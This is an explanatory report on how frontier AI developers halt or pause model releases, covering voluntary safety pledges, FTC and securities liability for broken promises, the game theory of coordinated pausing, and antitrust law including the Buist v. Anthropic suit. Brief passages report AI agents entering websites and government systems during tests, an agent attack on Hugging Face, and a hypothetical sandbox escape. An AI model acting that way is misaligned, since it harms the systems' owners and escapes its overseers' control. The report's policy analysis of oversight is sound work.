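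This argument is compatible with the lesson of the unilateralist's curse, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two concern different information. Developers are less likely to release a model by mistake if they have evidence that it is dangerous, but evidence that a rival is close behind encourages them to hurry. AISI's test results provided both kinds of evidence, alerting the world to what Mythos Preview could do and showing Anthropic that OpenAI had nearly caught up.

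In the model, a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy follows similar reasoning, since one of its remaining promises to delay expires when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic led OpenAI by a few weeks in April 2026, the model would predict a short halt.

The model gives the whole prize to one winner, but Anthropic and OpenAI can both sell their products, so a company that releases second loses only some revenue. The pressure to cut precautions should therefore be weaker than in the model. But the actual market is worse in another respect, because several companies can release dangerous products in the same year, while in the model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

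### What a lone halt can still do

Even a short delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. By early June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with Mythos Preview, and attackers cannot use a flaw once everyone has installed the repair. But Anthropic reported that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. If software maintainers could repair 300 a week, for instance, a nine-week delay would let them fix 2,700 of the 10,000, leaving the rest open when similar models became widely available.

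Cohen's objection that withholding a model holds back the people working on countermeasures applies only partly to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave defenders access first. But Anthropic had offered access to only about 200 organisations by June, and it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need tools of this kind.

A halt can also set an example. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release of GPT-2 was not particularly useful in itself, because others could easily copy the model, but that it might set a precedent for future projects. Several developers adopted staged release that year. Anthropic's influence on OpenAI in 2026 is less clear. OpenAI also gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, but it had its own safety framework and may have done so anyway.

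Finally, a halt can alert governments while they still have time to act. AISI tested Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement and advised organisations to improve their basic security, because it expected more models with similar abilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access, and Axios reported that by early May the Trump administration was considering safety reviews for new models. Governments could respond because Anthropic had described the model's abilities and let AISI test it. When OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra five months later, it published much less of its evidence, so regulators had less to act on.

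## Public pledges from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 Accord

A developer that halts a release on its own leaves its rivals free to go ahead. A pledge that several developers sign could hold them all to the same rule, and since 2023 frontier developers have signed three such public pledges at the invitation of governments. All three are voluntary, and only the one made in Seoul in 2024 includes a promise not to release a model.

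| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies and President Trump |
| Promise not to release | None | Yes, if a company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | None among its four steps |
| Deadline | None | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None |
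| Verifier | None for the pledge as a whole | None | An outside auditor that each company chooses |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed all three pledges, though Nvidia joined the first two late. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges but not the Accord.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained the first pledge from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It soon sought more signatories, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in 2024.

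The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish reports on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to share information about risks and to protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. The pledge covered only models more powerful than those already on the market and was to last until regulation dealt with much the same issues.

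A company could find a serious danger in its tests, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its pledge. The companies agreed to release a model's parameters only intentionally and after considering the security risks. This was the closest thing to a release rule, but it did not oblige them to halt a release because of those risks.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

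Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. It tests a new model with every safeguard it has and estimates the added risk at 3 in 10,000. Under the Seoul commitments, it must not release the model. But the developer chose the threshold and made the estimate, and it could raise the threshold to 5 in 10,000. It would have to explain how it arrived at the new figure but would not need anyone's approval.

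Because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, it could release GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity and still claim to have kept its pledge.

The Seoul text has no competitor clause, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have written one into their own frameworks. A company that released a model above its threshold because a rival had already done so would break the Seoul promise, unless it had first changed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it could not follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that does not depend on what others do.

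### The White House Accord of 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had halted GPT-6.1 Astra. The document is 308 words long, according to AI Central's critical commentary *Incumbent Advantage*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduce much of its text.

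Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, though antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on.

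The Accord requires companies to fix problems, but none of its four layers requires them to withhold a model until they have done so. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or a single method for testing models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text provides no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

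Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies could "define what counts as safety". AI Central also complained that every signatory already had controls of this kind, and that making them law would burden smaller developers without them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* was more favourable, arguing that outside audits would help reveal faults before they did harm and that companies could adapt their methods as the technology changed. But it pointed out that a new developer that had not signed could ignore the Accord. The use of an outside auditor improves on the two earlier pledges, provided the auditor is willing to criticise a client that can replace it.

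### How well companies kept the earlier pledges

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani measured compliance with the 2023 pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what each of the 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

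A company that guarded its parameters well but said nothing about it would also score zero, so the 17% partly reflects secrecy. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but a customer or government relying on the pledge has the same public information as the researchers, and for most of the companies that information did not show that they had kept it.

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the one to publish a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that twelve of the 20 signatories had published one. The deadline had passed ten months earlier. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months, but did not do so until August.

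Publishing a framework does not prove that a company would follow it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Outsiders could see that the details were late, but they would find it much harder to show that a company had released a model above its own risk threshold, because the company holds the evidence.

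### When a broken pledge is deceptive

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

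Northgate, an invented developer, announces in March that in tests its new model, N5, gave dangerous help with making pathogens. It states on its website that it will not release N5 until an outside laboratory has cleared it. In June, with a rival gaining customers, Northgate starts serving N5 to its subscribers under the name of an older model. No outside laboratory has cleared N5, and the statement is still on the website.

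The statement is now false and likely to mislead. It names one model and one condition, so a reasonable reader would take it literally, whereas "We put safety first" would be too vague to support a case. The statement also covers only N5, so releasing a retrained N6 instead would not have contradicted it.

Materiality is harder to establish. N5 mainly endangers strangers who might be killed by a pathogen, and a subscriber who uses the model to draft emails may not care whether a laboratory has tested it. However, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and Northgate also misled customers about which product they were using. The Accord's signatories may have made materiality easier to prove against themselves by writing that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public".

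The FTC often compares a company's words with its conduct. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* describes the agency's case against MoviePass, which sold a subscription for one cinema film a day. According to the FTC, the company invalidated the passwords of 75,000 of its heaviest users on a pretext. The Cato Institute suggests the FTC could use public AI commitments against developers in a similar way.

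Northgate could easily avoid all this by replacing its website statement in May with an announcement that it has changed its mind and will release N5 in June. New customers would then know the truth, and the FTC would have to show that the March promise was deceptive when Northgate made it, for example because the company never intended to keep it. Anthropic openly announced in February 2026 that it was withdrawing its pledge to pause, which makes a deception case over its later releases much harder to bring.

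State attorneys general enforce consumer laws with similar tests. Many states also let customers sue, which the FTC Act does not. In California, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, so a Northgate subscriber would have to show, for instance, that she would not have paid for an uncleared model. Some states can also penalise a developer under AI statutes for departing from its published framework.

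### Investors and contracts

Suppose Northgate is publicly traded and repeats in its July report to shareholders that N5 is unreleased. An investor buys 1,000 shares at $50. In August a newspaper reveals the release, and the price falls to $42. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, the investor must prove that Northgate knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about a material fact. He must also prove that he relied on the statement when he bought the shares and that it caused his loss. If shares across the industry fell 10% that day, the wider drop accounts for $5 of the $8 fall, and his claim shrinks from $8,000 to about $3,000.

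He would have a weaker case if Northgate had said nothing about N5 in July. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Courts also tend to dismiss broad statements about a company's values as too general for investors to rely on. Specific promises are riskier, especially in the documents for an initial public offering, because the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover those offerings.

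A public pledge is seldom a contract, because the company receives nothing in exchange and usually makes the pledge to nobody in particular. If Northgate wrote the promise about N5 into an agreement with a customer, that customer could sue for breach. Others might sue under promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce some promises made without a bargain. They would have to show that Northgate reasonably expected them to act on the promise, that they did so, and that enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice.

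The most interesting plaintiff might be a rival. Suppose one held back its own model for three months because Northgate had promised to wait, and lost $30 million in sales. Northgate could reply that it was addressing the public and had no reason to expect a competitor to give up sales, and a court might well agree. If the two companies had arranged to wait for each other, the rival would have a better argument for reliance but might face an antitrust problem.

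Courts are cautious about treating corporate statements as promises. In the early 1990s, Ypsilanti Township in Michigan sued General Motors for planning to close a car plant after receiving local tax relief. A trial judge ordered the company to keep production there. A state appeals court overturned the order in 1993 because it thought General Motors had expressed hopes and expectations, not a promise.

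### Why a court would rarely order a company to withhold the model

If the FTC won its case, it would most likely order Northgate to stop making false claims about its releases. Northgate could comply by withdrawing N5 or by telling the truth about it. Deception law prohibits a mismatch between what a company says and does, and the company can usually choose which to change.

Damages would not keep N5 off the market either. Investors would receive money for their losses, as would most customers with contracts. To get a permanent injunction, a private plaintiff generally has to show that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the order would serve the public interest. A subscriber who overpaid by $20 a month could hardly do so. Someone with evidence that N5 was helping people make pathogens would have a much stronger argument, but it would be based on the model's danger rather than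 the broken promise.

An FTC order can still do more than ban the original lie. The law firm Kelley Drye, arguing for shorter orders in *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome And Unfair* (2026), explains that FTC orders often restrict related conduct and now frequently require years of outside monitoring. The FTC might require Northgate to have an independent laboratory test each future model and to publish the results before release.

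The agency has also kept some technology out of use. In 2021 it required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy algorithms developed with users' photos, after the company failed to delete the photos of departing users as promised. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. But Everalbum had built its algorithms with data it misused, and Rite Aid's system had harmed customers. Northgate, by contrast, lied about when and under what name it would release N5. To get a similar order, the FTC would probably have to argue that the release was unfair, which requires showing that it was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh.

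Unlike a voluntary pledge, an order of this kind could bind a company's successors. Administrative orders last 20 years, according to Kelley Drye, and those from federal courts have no expiry date. The FTC usually applies them to a company's successors and assigns as well, so new managers or a buyer can't repeal them. Only the FTC or a court could lift the order on Northgate. Northgate's rivals would have no duties under it.

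The penalties also become much heavier once an order exists. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) it has had to use a slower procedure to recover consumers' money. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. A developer that quietly breaks a promise may therefore pay little the first time but could pay a great deal if it does so again under an order.

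### The FTC inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, the FTC disclosed an investigation of the AI industry that included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It had begun earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both used METR, one of the first outside evaluators in the field, to analyse incidents involving their AI agents.

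The FTC's investigation followed incidents since July in which agents entered websites or government systems during tests. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC may want the marketing material to compare the companies' safety claims with their conduct. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the investigation concerns potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers.

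On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors the same day that the inquiry could be expensive and lead to changes in how it designs its models. As of 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or given a date for the testimony.

No public information about the inquiry suggests that the FTC is investigating a broken promise to withhold a model. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies must be held accountable for the harm their chatbots cause, but he has also warned against letting them use safety concerns to obtain rules that shut out competitors. He may be more willing, then, to punish a developer for a misleading safety claim than to force it to withhold a model.

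## The 2026 calls to pace AI development and the lawsuit Buist v. Anthropic

None of the three public pledges requires a company to wait because a rival has halted a model. Developers could create such a duty by agreeing to stop, and in 2026 the heads of several frontier companies publicly called for something close to this. They wanted to "pace" AI development, or slow it enough for safety work to catch up. But American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and four of the companies' customers sued within a week of the calls.

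### From Anthropic's offer in June to the lawsuit in September

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point but was already speeding up its own development. The company expected to slow down or pause for a time if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

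This was close to a conditional commitment, a promise to stop if specified others verifiably stop too, although Anthropic said only that it "expects" to pause. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's conditions were demanding. Well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide disputes. No such arrangement existed, so Anthropic remained free to carry on.

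The condition does address the main weakness of an earlier appeal. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to the fact that no developer could be confident the others would follow.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The growing use of AI in AI research had alarmed him, and so had the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* sets out the three steps he proposed:

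- Each frontier company would give independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, training and safety work.
- Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to development.
- Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits that they could verify through inspections.

Companies might coordinate through checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified alignment certifications before developing it further or releasing it. Companies might also limit the computing power used for training, or the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. Amodei knew that antitrust law could impede such coordination. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS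 News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, endorsed the call the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported closer coordination on safety. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to "begin the work of providing this confidence", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

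On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

### What embedded evaluators could do

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei suggested organisations such as METR, whose staff would have access similar to employees'. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and independently assess each model's alignment. Holland & Knight points out that a company can do this without coordinating with competitors, so this part of the plan raises little antitrust risk.

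Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, but a bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to stop an activity. None of the functions that Holland & Knight lists for AI evaluators is a power to stop a release. Holland & Knight also describes evaluators that Anthropic has committed to, not ones already at work. Because Anthropic made the commitment alone, no other company has a contractual right to enforce it.

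Even without a veto, an evaluator could make it riskier for a developer to lift a halt. A developer that released a model against the written advice of evaluators who had watched its training would struggle to claim ignorance if something went wrong. Embedded evaluators could also provide the verification a joint pause needs, because each company would want someone inside the others.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

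*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for a joint pause, in five steps. The pause would start in response to a test result rather than on a fixed date, as in the Future of Life Institute's appeal.

Suppose developers A, B and C have joined the scheme. They or outside evaluators test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and A's newest model fails. A stops training the model and does not release it. It also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any it already sells and withholds research that would help others build one. A or a third party then notifies B and C, which pause their own similar models. A isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. The companies resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

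A halt under this scheme would therefore reach both other models and other companies. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, OpenAI and Google would have had to ask whether GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were similar to it before going ahead with them. (Alaga and Schuett designed it for dangerous capabilities, but they think that failed alignment tests could trigger it in principle.)

Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar two models must be and how bad a test result must be to count as a failure. If every large language model counts as similar, one company's bad result could stop the whole industry. If only models with the same design and training data count, a rival could release an equally dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold for failure to be high, because pausing is intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

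The scheme has four versions, which differ in what holds a developer to the pause:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public, and can resume whenever it likes.
- **A pausing agreement.** The developers promise one another in advance to pause under certain conditions. One that resumes early breaks its promise to the rest.
- **A common auditor.** Every developer has the same auditor test its models. If one model fails, the auditor notifies all of them and they pause.
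- **A legal requirement.** The law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. A developer cannot leave the scheme, and a regulator can punish it for ignoring the result.

A voluntary halt binds nobody, because a developer can lift its own halt alone. An agreement to pause might bind all its members if a developer has something to lose by breaking it.

### When a conditional commitment is stable

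A simple game shows how much verification a joint pause needs. Suppose companies A and B have each built a dangerous model and must either release it or pause for a year. The invented figures below give the value of each outcome to A and then to B, in billions of dollars, minus the losses each expects from accidents.

| | B pauses | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A releases** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

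If B pauses, A gets 10 by releasing and 8 by pausing. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing and 2 by pausing. A is better off releasing in both cases, and so is B. Both therefore release and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both paused. A bare promise to pause does not change this, because each company still gains by breaking it.

Now suppose each company promises to pause for as long as the other does, and an inspector checks both. If the inspector catches one preparing a secret release, the other releases too, and both get 5. A company with a probability *q* of being caught can expect 5*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 5*q*, from cheating. This is less than the 8 it gets from pausing if *q* is above 0.4. An inspector who catches half of all cheats therefore makes the pause stable, because cheating yields only 7.5. If the inspector catches only a quarter of them, cheating yields 8.75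 and each company still gains by releasing.

A penalty makes up for weak inspection. If a company that is caught must also pay $5 billion, the inspector needs to catch only a little over a fifth of cheats. A bigger prize requires better inspection. If being the only company to release were worth 14 instead of 10 and there were no penalty, the inspector would have to catch more than two-thirds of cheats.

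Inspection doesn't help if one company doesn't want a joint pause. Suppose A thinks the danger is exaggerated and values a joint pause at only 4. It would release even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still get 5. Only a penalty of more than $1 billion would keep it in the agreement. Anthropic's conditional offer thus assumes that the other frontier developers also prefer a joint pause to a race, and that any developer outside the agreement is too far behind to take customers from those in it.

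### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret to mean unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

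Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as *per se* illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that such agreements are so likely to harm competition that courts ordinarily need not examine them further. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling products, so Felstead thinks a court might treat it the same way. Competitors can be sued just for agreeing to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled that year.

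If a court applied the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would first have to show that the pause harmed competition, for instance by delaying better models. The developers would then offer a justification. Even if the court accepted it, the plaintiffs could win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would work as well. They might propose that the developers share their test results and that each then decide for itself whether to release its model.

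The developers' natural justification is safety, and the Supreme Court rejected a version of it in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court applied the rule of reason but called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

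The engineers had suppressed price competition on every project, safe or not, whereas developers pausing after a failed test would withhold only particular models for which they had evidence of danger. The people at risk from an AI model may also not be the ones buying it, so competition for customers does little to protect them. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient for such reasons.

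Courts have also been more tolerant of product standards. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. But it noted that courts usually apply the rule of reason to private standards if the body that sets them relies on expert judgement and prevents companies with a commercial interest from biasing the result. The companies lost because they packed a meeting to keep a rival's product out of an electrical code. Developers who want a lawful checkpoint would do better to have independent experts set a test than to agree among themselves when to release.

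### The features that make a pause hold

In the game above, the pause held because the companies had made commitments, an inspector watched them and cheating was penalized. The same features would help a plaintiff suing under section 1, who must prove that the companies agreed on something and did not merely behave alike. A written commitment to pause proves the agreement. A duty to notify rivals of a failed test means that competitors exchange information about unreleased products, and the inspector's reports are evidence that the companies monitored one another. Penalties for leaving make it hard to argue that each company slowed down by its own choice.

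Cartels also need monitoring and penalties. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that companies which collude on prices have to detect and deter secret price cuts. A court that found AI developers inspecting one another's data centres and fining those that trained too fast would see a resemblance to a cartel, even if all the developers sincerely feared a catastrophe.

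Felstead's view of the risk depends on how firmly a scheme commits its members. He sees little risk in voluntary pausing, which involves no agreement, and the most in a formal agreement to pause. He considers separate contracts with a common auditor easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. A statute requiring the pause would remove most of the risk, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

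An illegal agreement would not be binding anyway. The Supreme Court held in *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982) that a company sued for breaking a promise can defend itself by showing that the promise violated the antitrust laws. If A signed an agreement to pause and then released its model, and B sued for the agreed $5 billion, A could argue that the agreement was an illegal restraint on output. If A was right, it would keep both the money and its sales, and the agreement would lack the penalty that made the pause stable in the game.

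### What existing legal protections cover

Companies that want to cooperate can already get some antitrust protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government in time, the Act also limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Four developers could use it to build a shared safety laboratory and test methods for detecting deception in models.

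The Act would protect a pause much less. Its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict how members market their own products, and most that restrict their research outside the venture. The shared laboratory would qualify, but a promise by its members not to release models that failed its tests probably would not. Holland & Knight therefore describes the protection as partial.

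Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Developers planning a joint testing programme could use one to learn of any objections before they began. But the department can change its position, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so a company with a favourable letter could still face a case like *Buist*.

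### The claims in Buist v. Anthropic

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs also point to earlier contacts, starting with the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, in which people at AI companies described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

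The plaintiffs' evidence comes entirely from executives' public statements and press reports. The complaint cites no internal emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, describing the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign that they went ahead anyway.

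The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less for their money because ChatGPT and its competitors will improve more slowly. The proposed class consists of individuals in the United States who have bought subscriptions since 12 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against any joint limit on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates.

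The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. The order they want would leave OpenAI free to halt another model like GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would prohibit an agreement that made Google stop too.

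The case has several weaknesses. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and showing that competitors acted alike is not enough. In their public statements, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's general aim, but none accepted a particular limit on training or a date before which they would not release a model. When Altman wrote of "providing this confidence", he may have meant that OpenAI would demonstrate the safety of its own models. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that competitors had been talking for weeks. But they may have talked about security flaws and testing, which competitors can usually discuss lawfully.

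Amodei's request for a waiver is also weak evidence of guilt, because companies that intend to obey the law also ask whether a plan is legal. Antitrust law generally protects joint efforts to persuade the government to act, a principle that goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). A campaign for a waiver or for regulation would normally be protected, but a private agreement to slow down in the meantime would not.

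The harm may be even harder to prove. The plaintiffs sued only six days after the alleged agreement, which left little time for it to deprive subscribers of any improvement. Google and OpenAI have both launched new frontier models since then. To win damages, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good these products would have been without the agreement, and separate its effect from slowdowns that a company chose on its own, such as the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's training pauses. They have a better chance of obtaining an injunction, which requires only a threatened injury.

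SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, a private way to resolve disputes that companies often write into their terms of service. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This was the only ruling reported by mid-November, and it did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

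On 12 November, by contrast, a group of nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, all five companies would have to stop by court order, which would largely remove the antitrust problem.

### Do developers need an exemption?

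Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can stop developers from cooperating. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by states that need not follow federal policy. If a court found that a joint slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $12 each, the $600 million loss would be tripled to $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. A cautious lawyer might advise a company against joining even if it would probably win in court.

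Current and former American antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way to keep out new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". A legal analysis on Mondaq collects these remarks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

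Stanley Woodward, the antitrust division's current head, was more open to discussion. On 17 September he said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Yet companies had spent that week calling for a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, so they may have gone to other officials or waited until after he spoke.

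Much of this disagreement comes from failing to separate joint safety work from agreements to pause releases. If OpenAI discovers that its agents can escape from a common type of sandbox, it can probably warn Anthropic without an exemption. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern, and Woodward has suggested that they might update that guidance for AI. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. But the 2014 statement did not cover agreements about when to release a product. The officials make a persuasive case on warnings and shared tests, as Felstead does on a binding pause.

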